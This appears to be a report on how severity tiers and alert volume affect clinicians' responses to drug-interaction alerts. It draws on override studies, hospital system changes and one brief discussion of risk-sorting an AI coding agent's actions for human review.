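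Off-the-shelf software generally ignores such details. It issues an alert whenever two drugs that could interact are on the patient's list, as Malone (2023) explains in a report on a US research project to improve these alerts. Some ratings use words such as "probable" to describe how strong the evidence for an interaction is. In Wolters Kluwer's *Using the Interactions Module*, for example, a major rating requires a severe interaction whose documentation is "suspected", "probable" or "established". These words don't measure the probability of harm, since an established interaction could still harm only one patient in 10,000.

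Researchers have also paid much less attention to probability than to severity. Riedmann, Jung and colleagues (2011), in *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts*, searched the literature for factors that could help rank alerts and found 20, including severity and probability as separate factors. They suggested, for instance, warning about an anticoagulant only if the chance of internal bleeding exceeds 5%. Of the 133 relevant passages they collected, 18 discussed severity and two discussed probability. None of the five experts they interviewed mentioned probability.

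Two drug interactions that can both kill may share a tier even if one is a thousand times more likely to be fatal. Hospital alerts are a reasonable test of tiering by severity, but they provide little evidence about a scheme that also estimates probability well.

### Sorting the actions of AI agents

There is much less evidence on whether people would sort an AI agent's actions consistently. Turan simulated a tiring reviewer using 125 actions by a coding agent, and also measured how well three raters agreed on the risk of those actions. The raters were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly compliance-minded reviewer. Their kappa was 0.52, conventionally called moderate, but this doesn't measure agreement between humans.

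The raters differed mostly in how much risk they would tolerate, as Turan designed them to. The pragmatic rater called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, while the cautious and compliance-minded raters agreed fairly well with each other (kappa 0.71). People in real organisations differ in similar ways, and more information about an action wouldn't necessarily settle their disagreements, so someone with authority would have to choose a tolerance for risk. We can't conclude from the kappa of 0.52 that agent actions are easier to sort than drug interactions, because kappa depends on the mix of cases and Turan deliberately chose many hard ones.

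### Two kinds of mis-sorting

A sorting error can leave a dangerous case unreviewed or send a harmless one to reviewers.

Even a skilled reviewer can't catch a dangerous case they never see. *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records* (McEvoy, Sittig and colleagues, 2016) tested 19 systems at 13 US healthcare sites by placing simulated orders for drug pairs from the government-sponsored high-priority list. Only 69% of the pairs produced an alert. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 27% to 93%, and results differed even between sites that used the same vendor's software. Experts had agreed that these interactions were high priority, but many hospitals had not put that agreement into practice.

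Gaps of this size could undo the benefit of tiering. In the earlier invented example, reviewing only the severe class was safer if the reviewer caught more than about 35% of its errors. If 31% of those errors end up in the unreviewed class, the reviewer has to catch more than 51% of the remaining severe errors for tiering to still be safer.

Harmless cases in the reviewed class use up reviewers' attention and make real problems rarer among the cases they see. Such cases seem to be common. At one institution, the 33 interactions that experts considered too minor for an interruption made up 36% of the interactions displayed. *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015) reports that a panel at another medical centre lowered the severity of 99 of the 201 most frequent alerts. The number of alerts also depends heavily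 on the database. In a simulation by Fung and colleagues, the same prescriptions produced 25 alerts per 1,000 with First DataBank, 84 with Multum and 145 with Micromedex.

Hospitals are likely to notice crowding from pointless alerts before they notice missing alerts, because staff complain about the pointless ones and the software logs them, while an alert that never appeared leaves no record. Malone attributes much of the failure to make alerts meaningful to fear of liability, which gives publishers a reason to include a warning when in doubt. Raising the cut-off for alerts reduces crowding but lets more of the dangerous cases through unreviewed, and a hospital that responds only to complaints will tend to make that trade without seeing the cases it misses.

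### When a correct threshold stops being correct

Even a well-chosen threshold can become wrong when the cases change. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google system on mammograms from 12 National Health Service screening sites in London. The system scores each mammogram and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score is above a threshold. In the study, its recommendations did not affect anyone's care.

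The team had set the threshold using historical data, mostly from 2016, and the trial began in late 2023. They wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above that of the first human reader. After about two weeks they found that it was far higher, and raised the threshold:

| | AI recall rate | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| **Service 1, original threshold** | 11.3% | 3.8% |
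| **Service 1, new threshold** | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| **Service 2, original threshold** | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| **Service 2, new threshold** | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The second service was still well over the target after the change, although the system hadn't become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Given a randomly chosen breast with cancer and another without, it scored the one with cancer higher about 98% of the time in both the old data and the new. The problem was where the threshold had been set. Kelly and colleagues point to newer X-ray machines, human readers who had become more selective, and changes in the mix of patients. In the older data, the system had already recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of machine, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor.

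This drift put many healthy women in the recall class, which the team could see within two weeks by counting recalls. Drift in the other direction would have lowered the recall rate, but so would a more accurate system. Telling the two apart requires knowing which women had cancer, and some cancers are found only at the next screening, three years later. Screening found cancer in 73 of the 9,266 women in the whole trial.

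## Hospital records of overridden alerts

When a drug interaction alert appears, the hospital's software records whether the clinician changes the order or overrides the alert and goes ahead. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90%.

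Neither average is a reliable guide to any particular hospital. Override rates in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, and in the 2024 meta-analysis nearly all the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. The share of overrides that researchers judged inappropriate varied even more, from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes.

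An override rate of 80% or 90% could mean that clinicians have stopped reading the alerts, or that they read them and were right to go ahead.

### Why a perfect reviewer would override most alerts

Suppose doctors enter 10,000 orders, and 100 of them (1%) would cause a dangerous interaction. Alert software with a sensitivity of 95% flags 95 of those 100 orders. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 10% of the 9,900 safe orders, which adds 990 false alarms. The doctors therefore see 1,085 alerts, and about 8.8% of them point to a real problem (the positive predictive value). A perfect reviewer would change the 95 dangerous orders and override the other 990 alerts, for an override rate of 91%.

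Worse reviewers can have similar or identical override rates:

| Reviewer | Override rate | Dangerous orders corrected, out of 95 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 91.2% | 95 |
| Catches half of the real problems and never changes a safe order | 95.6% | About 48 |
| Changes as many orders as the perfect reviewer, but picks them at random | 91.2% | About 8 |
| Ignores every alert | 100% | 0 |

A lower override rate isn't necessarily better, either. A doctor in this example who overrode only 79.8% of alerts would change about 219 orders, and at least 124 of those would have been safe. Some of the patients whose safe orders were changed would lose the best drug for their condition.

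The ideal override rate also depends on the software's specificity. If specificity rose to 99%, there would be 99 false alarms instead of 990, and the perfect reviewer's override rate would fall to 51%. Two hospitals with equally attentive doctors could therefore have override rates 40 percentage points apart.

These numbers are invented, but some real systems resemble them. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, the software raised alerts at a rate of 10.5% across 374,133 medication orders, and reviewers who read the medical records found only 28 of 382 sampled alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The sample came from 20 medications whose alerts doctors often override, so the share of relevant alerts across the whole system was probably higher.

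### Pharmacists' reviews of "very severe" alerts

A low positive predictive value makes a high override rate defensible, but only a review of individual cases can show whether clinicians overrode the right alerts.

University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, sorts drug interactions into three tiers. To override an alert in the top tier, "very severe", a doctor must type a reason and confirm it with a password. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, found that doctors overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts in this tier over two years. Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and made a recommendation in 453 cases (3.2%).

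Much of the problem was a crude rule in the software, which raises an alert when a doctor prescribes two interacting drugs within seven days of each other, even if the patient stops one before starting the other. Doctors often switch patients from one anticoagulant to another, and pairs of anticoagulants accounted for half of all alerts. When pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of this kind, they found that the patient was still due to receive both drugs in 88 cases (1.1%). Doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88, which suggests they had overlooked the problem rather than disagreed about it. When the hospital surveyed its doctors, 56 named the anticoagulant alert the least useful and 53 named it the most useful.

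The results for individual drug pairs are less reassuring than the overall 3.2%:

| Drug pair | Share of alerts that doctors overrode | Share of reviewed overrides in which pharmacists recommended something |
|---|---|---|
| A factor Xa inhibitor (a type of anticoagulant) with another anticoagulant | 92.4% | 1.1% (80 of 7,216) |
| A drug that the liver enzyme CYP3A4 breaks down, with one that boosts the enzyme | 92.4% | 17.8% (19 of 107) |
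| Valproic acid, used for epilepsy, with a carbapenem antibiotic | 88.9% | 15.9% (10 of 63) |
| Simvastatin or atorvastatin with certain macrolide antibiotics | 86.6% | 12.6% (60 of 477) |

Doctors overrode the first two types of alert equally often, although pharmacists were about 16 times as likely to step in after doctors overrode the second. Doctors who weighed each alert carefully should have overridden the second type less often. They may have grown used to dismissing anticoagulant alerts and carried the habit over, or they may not have known which drug pairs mattered. But they didn't treat all alerts alike, since they overrode only 43.4% of those about taking a macrolide with droperidol or pimozide. Pharmacists found nothing to correct in the 57 overrides of this type that they reviewed.

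Even with this second check, the detection rate (d in the earlier model) remains unknown. If the 3.2% holds for all 33,888 overrides, about 1,070 of them called for a recommendation. Doctors accepted about 4,520 alerts, but the study doesn't report how many were real problems. If all of them were, doctors caught about 81% of the real problems that the software flagged, but if most were false alarms, doctors caught far fewer.

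The pharmacists were also reviewers looking for rare errors. They reviewed roughly 20 overrides a day with the doctor's justification in front of them, and about one in 32 led to a recommendation. Reviewers tend to miss errors under these conditions, so 3.2% may be an underestimate.

### One alert in eleven

Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues (2022), in *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, studied 274 patients aged 65 or over at two Swedish health centres. The Swedish system shows alerts as coloured buttons in the prescribing software. Two specialist physicians read each patient's records and judged that 35 of the 405 alerts (9%) justified action before the next regular visit.

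The severity classes carried some information:

| Class of alert | Alerts | Alerts that justified action |
|---|---|---|
| B: clinical relevance uncertain or variable | 199 | 0 |
| C: manageable by changing the dose or separating the times of intake | 197 | 31 (16%) |
| D: avoid the combination | 9 | 4 (44%) |

These results support tiering at the bottom of the scale, since a clinic could have hidden the B alerts, almost half of the total, without missing a justified action. The results are less encouraging at the top. A clinic that reviewed only D alerts would have had a manageable nine to look at, but would have left 31 of the 35 justified actions unreviewed. An individual D alert was more likely to justify action, but there were so many more C alerts that they accounted for most of the justified actions.

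The 9% counts only problems that remained after the patient's own doctor had had a chance to deal with them, so it isn't quite a positive predictive value. For example, all 20 C alerts involving the anticoagulant warfarin concerned patients whose blood clotting a clinic was already monitoring adequately. Tukukino and colleagues suggest that some of that monitoring may have started because of an alert, in which case the alerts were more useful than the 9% suggests. However, the doctors had not dealt with the 35 remaining problems despite an alert, and the study couldn't establish why.

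### Boston, where two standards gave opposite answers

A study of outpatient care in the Boston area covered more than 157,000 alerts of many types, shown to 1,718 clinicians. They overrode 52% of the alerts, and 53% of the overrides were appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*. The results by type, which Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) include in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, are much more varied:

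| Type of alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Poor kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, although nearly all the allergy overrides were right and nearly all the kidney overrides were wrong. The base-rate defence also fails for the interaction alerts. If clinicians overrode 60.2% of them and 88% of those overrides were wrong, they should have responded differently to at least 53% of the alerts, far more than 8.8%.

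Another Boston study found a much larger share of overrides appropriate, though it appears to cover the same interaction alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) covered the same three years and reported the same 1,718 prescribers and 60.2% override rate. The health system had already removed many unimportant warnings. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. Choosing these clinicians should, if anything, have lowered that share, so the gap between 68% and the other study's 12% probably comes mostly from different standards.

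The 68.2% came from a first screening based largely on the drugs involved. Overrides counted as inappropriate if the drug combination raised the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to drugs such as antidepressants, and as appropriate if they involved eye drops or creams. A pharmacist then read the charts to see whether clinicians had followed through on the reasons they gave. In 121 otherwise appropriate overrides, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient, but only 43 (35.5%) of those patients were monitored. Clinicians took the appropriate action in 214 of the 338 cases that passed the first screening, so if follow-through were also required, 43% of the 496 overrides would count as appropriate instead of 68%.

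The reasons recorded in alert logs are hard to trust. Doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020, as Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The most common reason was "Will monitor as recommended", at 33%, and in 13% of cases the doctor chose no reason. The log can't show whether anyone monitored those patients. The menus of reasons are part of the problem, since a study summarised by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) found 177 different override reasons in use at ten sites, many irrelevant to drug interactions.

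Across the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides of interaction alerts that raters judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Raters within a study usually agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, but they were applying the same written criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that the criteria were sound. The Swedish physicians, who judged each patient's overall situation, had a kappa of 0.44 before they discussed their disagreements.

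### Whether overrides lead to harm

Patient outcomes could show which standard is closer to the truth, but only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at harm from drugs. The review lists all five as finding that inappropriate overrides increased this harm.

Studies that compare care with and without alerts test whether the whole arrangement helps, overrides included. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of many types of medication alert, and almost all of them found better prescribing. Prescribing can improve even when override rates are high, since the perfect reviewer in the example overrides 91% of alerts and still corrects 95 dangerous orders.

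The evidence on drug interaction alerts is weaker. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable studies, seven of them randomised, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts roughly doubled the odds of the desired change in prescribing. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher, so the alerts may have prevented a good deal of harm or none. Even if alerts clearly failed to reduce harm, that wouldn't prove clinicians were inattentive, because an alert about a harmless combination can't prevent harm however carefully someone reads it.

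### Do more alerts cause more overrides?

If fatigue is the problem, clinicians who see more alerts should respond worse to them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two versions of this idea on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The first is cognitive overload, in which people with too much information can't pick out what matters. The second is desensitisation, in which people gradually stop noticing a warning they have seen many times.

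The clearest results concern reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination that is due. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders generally did not fall over time. The exception was the flu vaccination reminder, for which acceptance peaked early and then dropped. This may be because patients who come in late in the season have often had the vaccine elsewhere.

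These results support overload within a visit more than general tiredness or desensitisation. But acceptance can fall without any loss of attention. If a patient needs only one thing done, a perfect clinician accepts half the reminders when the software shows two, and a quarter when it shows four. Ancker and colleagues couldn't check which of their more than one million reminders were relevant. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which goes against a simple volume effect.

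The study could show very little about drug alerts because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left almost no room for acceptance to fall further. Such a low rate is appropriate only if fewer than 1% of the alerts were worth acting on. Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts over four times as often as physicians did, which suggests that at least one of the two groups was responding badly.

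Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, tested whether physicians at the University of Washington who saw more alerts overrode a larger share of them, and found no such effect. Over four days, 461 physicians overrode 93% of 2,455 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The number of alerts a physician saw explained only 3% of the variation in override rates, which is compatible with no relationship. They conclude that alert fatigue doesn't seem to contribute to overrides.

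That conclusion goes a little too far. Physicians in the study saw an average of only 1.3 alerts a day, so it provides little evidence about what happens at 50 a day. With an override rate of 93%, busier physicians also couldn't have done much worse. And if physicians had already learned from years of useless alerts to click past them, the number they saw in a particular four days might not matter. The result does count against the idea that doctors override alerts because many warnings during a shift wear them down, since these doctors saw few alerts and still overrode nearly all of them.

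Evidence on repetition is just as mixed. Bittmann, Haefeli and Seidling (2022), in *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 60 articles and found one study in which repeated alerts had 30% higher odds of acceptance and another in which the odds were 97% lower. The second study looked at repeats for the same patient and medication, where overriding again often makes sense because a doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has no reason to decide differently when renewing the prescription. In Ancker's data, clinicians who had already overridden a drug alert overrode later repeats 99.9% of the time.

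*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes a similar pattern with alerts about painkillers that may not suit a patient's genes. Overrides became more likely with each additional alert, but the alerts also appeared for refills, when the clinician might know that the patient had tolerated the drug. Clinicians accepted alerts more often when more time had passed since the last prescription. They may have forgotten the last alert, or they may no longer have been sure that the drug suited the patient.

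There are also some signs of real desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts inviting them to refer patients to a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) report in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* that the override rate for opioid allergy alerts at two Boston hospitals rose over a decade to 89.7% in 2013. However, 38.2% of the recorded reactions were things like an upset stomach, which aren't true allergies, so doctors may instead have learned that many of these alerts were wrong.

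An older study of warfarin alerts, also cited by Ancker and colleagues, has the most relevant finding for tiering. Its researchers judged which overrides were inappropriate and found that these were associated with only one factor, the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is close to what the fatigue account predicts, because the outcome is bad responses and not just overrides. But the finding is a correlation, and patients on many drugs trigger more minor alerts and also require harder decisions, so their doctors might make more mistakes even without the minor alerts. Most of the research in Bittmann's review has the same weakness, since only nine studies tested a deliberate change. Comparisons of hospitals that have changed their tiers can test cause and effect more directly.

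### Measuring alert fatigue

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of electronic alerts for physicians and found only one that gave an explicit rule for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which assumes the link between the two that researchers are trying to test. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

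Whether a hospital measures all overrides or only inappropriate ones affects what it should do. Ray and colleagues note that in the large Boston study, interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. If general fatigue were the cause, they argue, clinicians would override every type of alert at about the same rate. Clinicians may instead have underestimated how serious interactions are. If so, showing severity more clearly might help, but cutting the number of alerts might not, and could remove some that mattered.

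Ray's group proposes to define alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet tested this measure. It improves on the override rate because it doesn't count a clinician who correctly dismisses a false alarm as fatigued. A hospital could also use it to distinguish clinicians who have stopped responding well from those who never did.

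The baseline may be hard to get. A hospital that has shown interaction alerts for 15 years has no record of how its current doctors would respond if the alerts were new to them. If they were already ignoring nearly all alerts when measurement began, their responses could hardly get worse, and the hospital would detect no fatigue. Newton and colleagues (2026), who interviewed hospital clinicians, describe alert fatigue as a continuum and recommend asking clinicians about it as well. That might help where the baseline is missing, though people who have stopped noticing alerts may misjudge how many they miss.

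Combining all appropriate responses into one rate can also hide a failure to correct dangerous orders. In the example with a positive predictive value of 8.8%, a reviewer who overrides every alert still responds appropriately to 91.2% of them, because most alerts are false alarms. That is less than nine percentage points below a perfect reviewer's rate, yet the perfect reviewer corrects 95 dangerous orders and this one corrects none. Adding more useless alerts would raise this reviewer's rate.

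A hospital could avoid this by calculating the rate separately for alerts that point to real problems, which would give the detection rate for the problems its software flags. This would take a lot of expert time. At a positive predictive value of 8.8%, experts would have to judge about 1,140 alerts, including the ones that clinicians accepted, to find 100 that point to real problems. They would have to repeat the work later to see whether the rate had fallen.

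## Comparisons of alert systems with and without severity tiers

The most direct evidence on tiering comes from comparing clinicians who see tiered alerts with clinicians who don't, or from following one hospital as it changes its tiers. The main studies report the acceptance rate, which is the share of warnings after which the clinician cancels or changes the order.

### Two hospitals using the same checking service

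*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) analysed alerts from two academic medical centres over a year starting in February 2004. Both hospitals checked inpatient orders with the same drug interaction service, but only one displayed the alerts differently according to severity, with a hard stop for the most severe.

| | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
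|---|---|---|
| **Number of alerts** | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| **Acceptance of the most severe alerts** | 100% | 34% |
| **Acceptance of moderately severe alerts** | 29% | 10% |
| **Acceptance of all alerts** | 29% | 10% |

A hard stop prevents the order from going through, so even doctors who never read the most severe alerts would have accepted all of them. The 100% acceptance rate for those alerts is therefore not evidence of attention. The moderate alerts are a better test because doctors at both hospitals could override them, and those at the tiered hospital accepted them almost three times as often. At both hospitals, the overall acceptance rate matches the moderate rate, which suggests that the most severe alerts were a tiny share of the total and that the hard stop added little to the overall gap between the hospitals.

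A 2007 presentation slide with nearly the same results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, gives alert fatigue as the likely reason for the gap in the moderate tier, because the tiered hospital interrupted its doctors less often. If so, a hospital that sorted its alerts by severity but still interrupted doctors for all of them might not see the benefit. The comparison can't separate the effect of sorting alerts from the effect of interrupting less. It also can't rule out that doctors at the tiered hospital were always more willing to change their orders, because the hospitals had different staff, patients and ordering software, and there are no figures from before the tiers existed.

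The doctors at the untiered hospital accepted the most severe alerts more than three times as often as the moderate ones, so they must have been telling serious warnings from lesser ones at least some of the time. They still went ahead with about two-thirds of the most dangerous combinations. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno's study with one of electronic prescribing in which the severity of an alert made little difference to whether clinicians accepted it.

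### A hospital that lost its hard stops

Over two decades, staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had built an alert system around a short list of important drug interactions. On 31 May 2015, the hospital replaced it with a commercial record system from Epic and a standard interaction database from First DataBank. Both systems had three tiers, but in the new one the tiers differed only in colour, icon and label.

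Researchers compared outpatient alerts in the last six months of the old system and the first six months of the new one:

| Tier | Old system | Acceptance | New system | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Most severe** | Hard stop | 100% | Interrupts, but the clinician can override | 8.4% |
| **Moderate** | Interrupts and requires a reason to override | 29.3% | Interrupts, with an optional reason | 7.5% |
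| **Least severe** | Passive note | Not comparable | Interrupts, with an optional reason | Not comparable |

The 100% acceptance rate again came from a hard stop. Once clinicians could override the alerts marked as most severe, they accepted only 8.4% of them, less than one percentage point above the rate for moderate alerts. The colours and labels seem to have made almost no difference. Clinicians who had worked for years with a system that blocked the worst combinations may even have taken the option to override as a sign that a combination was tolerable, though nobody tested this.

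Acceptance may have fallen because the new database raised many more false alarms. The hospital went from about 2 interruptive interaction alerts per 100 orders to about 11, while overall acceptance fell from 30.7% to 6.2%. That is about 0.6 accepted alerts per 100 orders under the old system and 0.7 under the new one. Clinicians were therefore changing orders about as often as before, as one would expect if they were just as careful and nearly all the extra alerts were irrelevant.

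But acceptance also fell for identical pairs of drugs. These were the three most common moderate alerts in the old system:

| Drug pair | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Citalopram (an antidepressant) with omeprazole (for stomach acid) | 29.6% | 8.9% |
| Amlodipine (for blood pressure) with simvastatin (for cholesterol) | 20.6% | 5.8% |
| Ciprofloxacin (an antibiotic) with warfarin (an anticoagulant) | 31.7% | 17.9% |

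The interactions were the same, so extra false alarms elsewhere in the database can't directly explain these falls. For the three most common pairs that the old system had blocked, acceptance in the new system was 15.6% to 21.6%. An expert panel had judged that doctors should never prescribe the drugs in these pairs together.

The same thing happened in the hospital's intensive care units. In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) compared the last three months of 2011 with the same months of 2015 and found that the override rate for interaction alerts rose from 72.9% to 97.0%. The rate also rose for three closely related types of alert about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. For alerts about combining the antipsychotic haloperidol with another such drug, for example, it rose from 73.2%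 to 96.2%.

### Why acceptance fell

The Brigham changed so much at once that a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of tiering. The old outpatient system showed an interaction alert as soon as the clinician selected a drug. The new one waited until the clinician signed the orders, when they had done more work and may have been more committed to the drug. It also showed alerts for several orders together and let the clinician override them all with one click, whereas the old system required a response to each pair of interacting drugs.

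Accepting an alert may also have become more work. Clinicians told Wong's group that they sometimes had to re-enter all their orders to change just one. If overriding takes one click and accepting means re-entering every order, even a clinician who is rested and reads every alert has a reason to override the borderline ones. This fits the account in which reviewers weigh effort against the consequences of an error.

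The hospital ran one cleaner test of fatigue. On 1 March 2016, it stopped showing the least severe interaction alerts unless a clinician asked for them, and left the other tiers unchanged. This cut interruptive interaction alerts by 50.5%. Over the next six months, clinicians accepted 12.7% of the most severe alerts, up from 9.1%, and 9.2% of moderate ones, up from 6.9%. Both increases were statistically significant. Since the remaining tiers contained the same kinds of alert as before, clinicians probably did respond differently.

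The improvement was small, however. In the moderate tier, clinicians regained 2.3 of the roughly 22 percentage points lost in the switch, or about a tenth, even though hiding the lowest tier of interaction alerts had removed around 60% of those the new system added. This comparison somewhat understates what cutting alerts can do, because clinicians also see warnings about allergies, doses and duplicate drugs. Medication alerts of all kinds had risen from about 9 to 36 per 100 orders, and hiding the lowest tier only brought them down from about 35 to 28.

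Lost credibility could also explain why so little of clinicians' attention returned. Clinicians who have learned that most of a system's warnings are useless may keep ignoring them after the hospital removes the least useful ones, at least until they notice that the rest are worth reading. If so, adding bad alerts loses clinicians' attention much more easily than removing them regains it. The hospital saw no sign of attention recovering on its own in the two years after the switch, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

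The Brigham researchers think that workflow changes, especially the loss of strong differences between tiers, mattered most. Their main support is an earlier result, which they describe as acceptance rising from 34% to 100% in the top tier and from 10% to 29% in the middle tier when one system added tiers. But the percentages match those of Paterno and colleagues, who compared two hospitals in the same year and did not observe either one adding tiers. The result is therefore weaker evidence that adding tiers raises acceptance than the Brigham researchers suggest.

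The loss of strong tiers also leaves part of the fall in acceptance unexplained. Doctors at Paterno's untiered hospital accepted 34% of the most severe alerts, while clinicians at the Brigham accepted 8.4% after the switch. If losing strong tiers were the only cause, the two figures should be closer. The Brigham's top tier may have contained more irrelevant alerts, or batch overrides and late timing may have caused much of the fall.

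### Switching off a whole tier

The alert system at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore interrupted clinicians for both "intermediate" and "severe" drug interactions. Both alerts used the same font and colour, and clinicians had to click a "Details" button to see the severity. In January 2014, the hospital switched off the intermediate alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight et al., 2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after.

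The share of medication orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. To see what clinicians were responding to, Knight and colleagues focused on orders that triggered only one alert:

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% (398 of 19,217) | 3.9% (175 of 4,461) |
| Drug allergy | 21.4% (486 of 2,274) | 17.9% (394 of 2,199) |
| Duplicate drug | 7.7% (1,429 of 18,544) | 7.7% (1,799 of 23,290) |

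Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled after intermediate alerts were removed, but clinicians may not have changed their behaviour at all. Suppose they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts, and there were as many of these before the change as after it. Severe alerts would then account for 175 of the 398 alerts accepted before the change. The other 223 would have been intermediate alerts, out of about 14,750, an acceptance rate of 1.5%. Removing these would raise the average even if nobody paid more attention to the rest. Knight and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because their data from before the change didn't distinguish the two severities.

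The other types of alert are a better test of general fatigue, because the hospital hadn't changed their rules. If fewer interruptions leave clinicians with more attention, they should have responded better to allergy and duplicate alerts too. The hospital had hoped for this, but acceptance of duplicate alerts stayed the same and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. The fall may be partly due to looking only at single alerts. An order that once triggered both an allergy alert and an intermediate interaction alert now counted as a single allergy alert, so the two periods contained slightly different kinds of order.

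Even so, the result counts against the idea that removing some minor warnings will make clinicians attentive to the rest. It doesn't show how they would respond in a system with few bad alerts, because one order in six still triggered a warning. Many of these warnings were probably pointless, because the system warned of a duplicate order whenever the patient had received the same drug in the past 24 hours, even if doctors commonly reorder that drug more than once a day.

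A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units had a more encouraging result. Medical Xpress' *Study shows a computerized decision support system reduces high-risk drug combinations* (2024) reports that a national panel of intensive-care doctors and hospital pharmacists decided which drug combinations were dangerous or needed extra monitoring in these units. The new version of the software warned only about those. All the units eventually got the new system, in random order (a stepped-wedge design), so it is much harder to attribute the results to differences between hospitals.

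The trial included 9,887 patients. With the tailored alerts, the number of high-risk combinations given per 1,000 drug administrations fell by 12% after adjustment for differences between units and patients (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Monitoring improved when doctors couldn't avoid a risky combination, and patients spent less time in intensive care. The main outcome is a better measure than an acceptance rate because it counts the drugs patients received, so removing easy-to-ignore alerts can't improve it automatically.

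However, only five of the nine units were using interaction alerts before the trial. The change removed low-risk alerts in those five and introduced alerts in the other four. The 12% therefore combines the benefit of having fewer alerts with the benefit of having any. It is good evidence that a short list chosen for a particular setting is useful, but a hospital with too many alerts can't use it to estimate how much it would gain by cutting them.

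Bayview used its vendor's severity classes to choose which alerts to keep, without checking whether the classes suited its patients, while the Dutch panel reviewed combinations with intensive care in mind. This difference may matter more than the number of alerts removed, because commercial databases often rate severity differently and a vendor's top tier can still include many false alarms.

### Tiers that act and tiers that label

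Hospitals use "tier" to mean two things. Some tiers change what happens to an order, for example by blocking it, requiring a reason, or sending it to another person. Others change only how the warning looks. If a clinician reads nothing and always takes the quickest way through, a hard stop still prevents their most dangerous orders, but a red icon doesn't.

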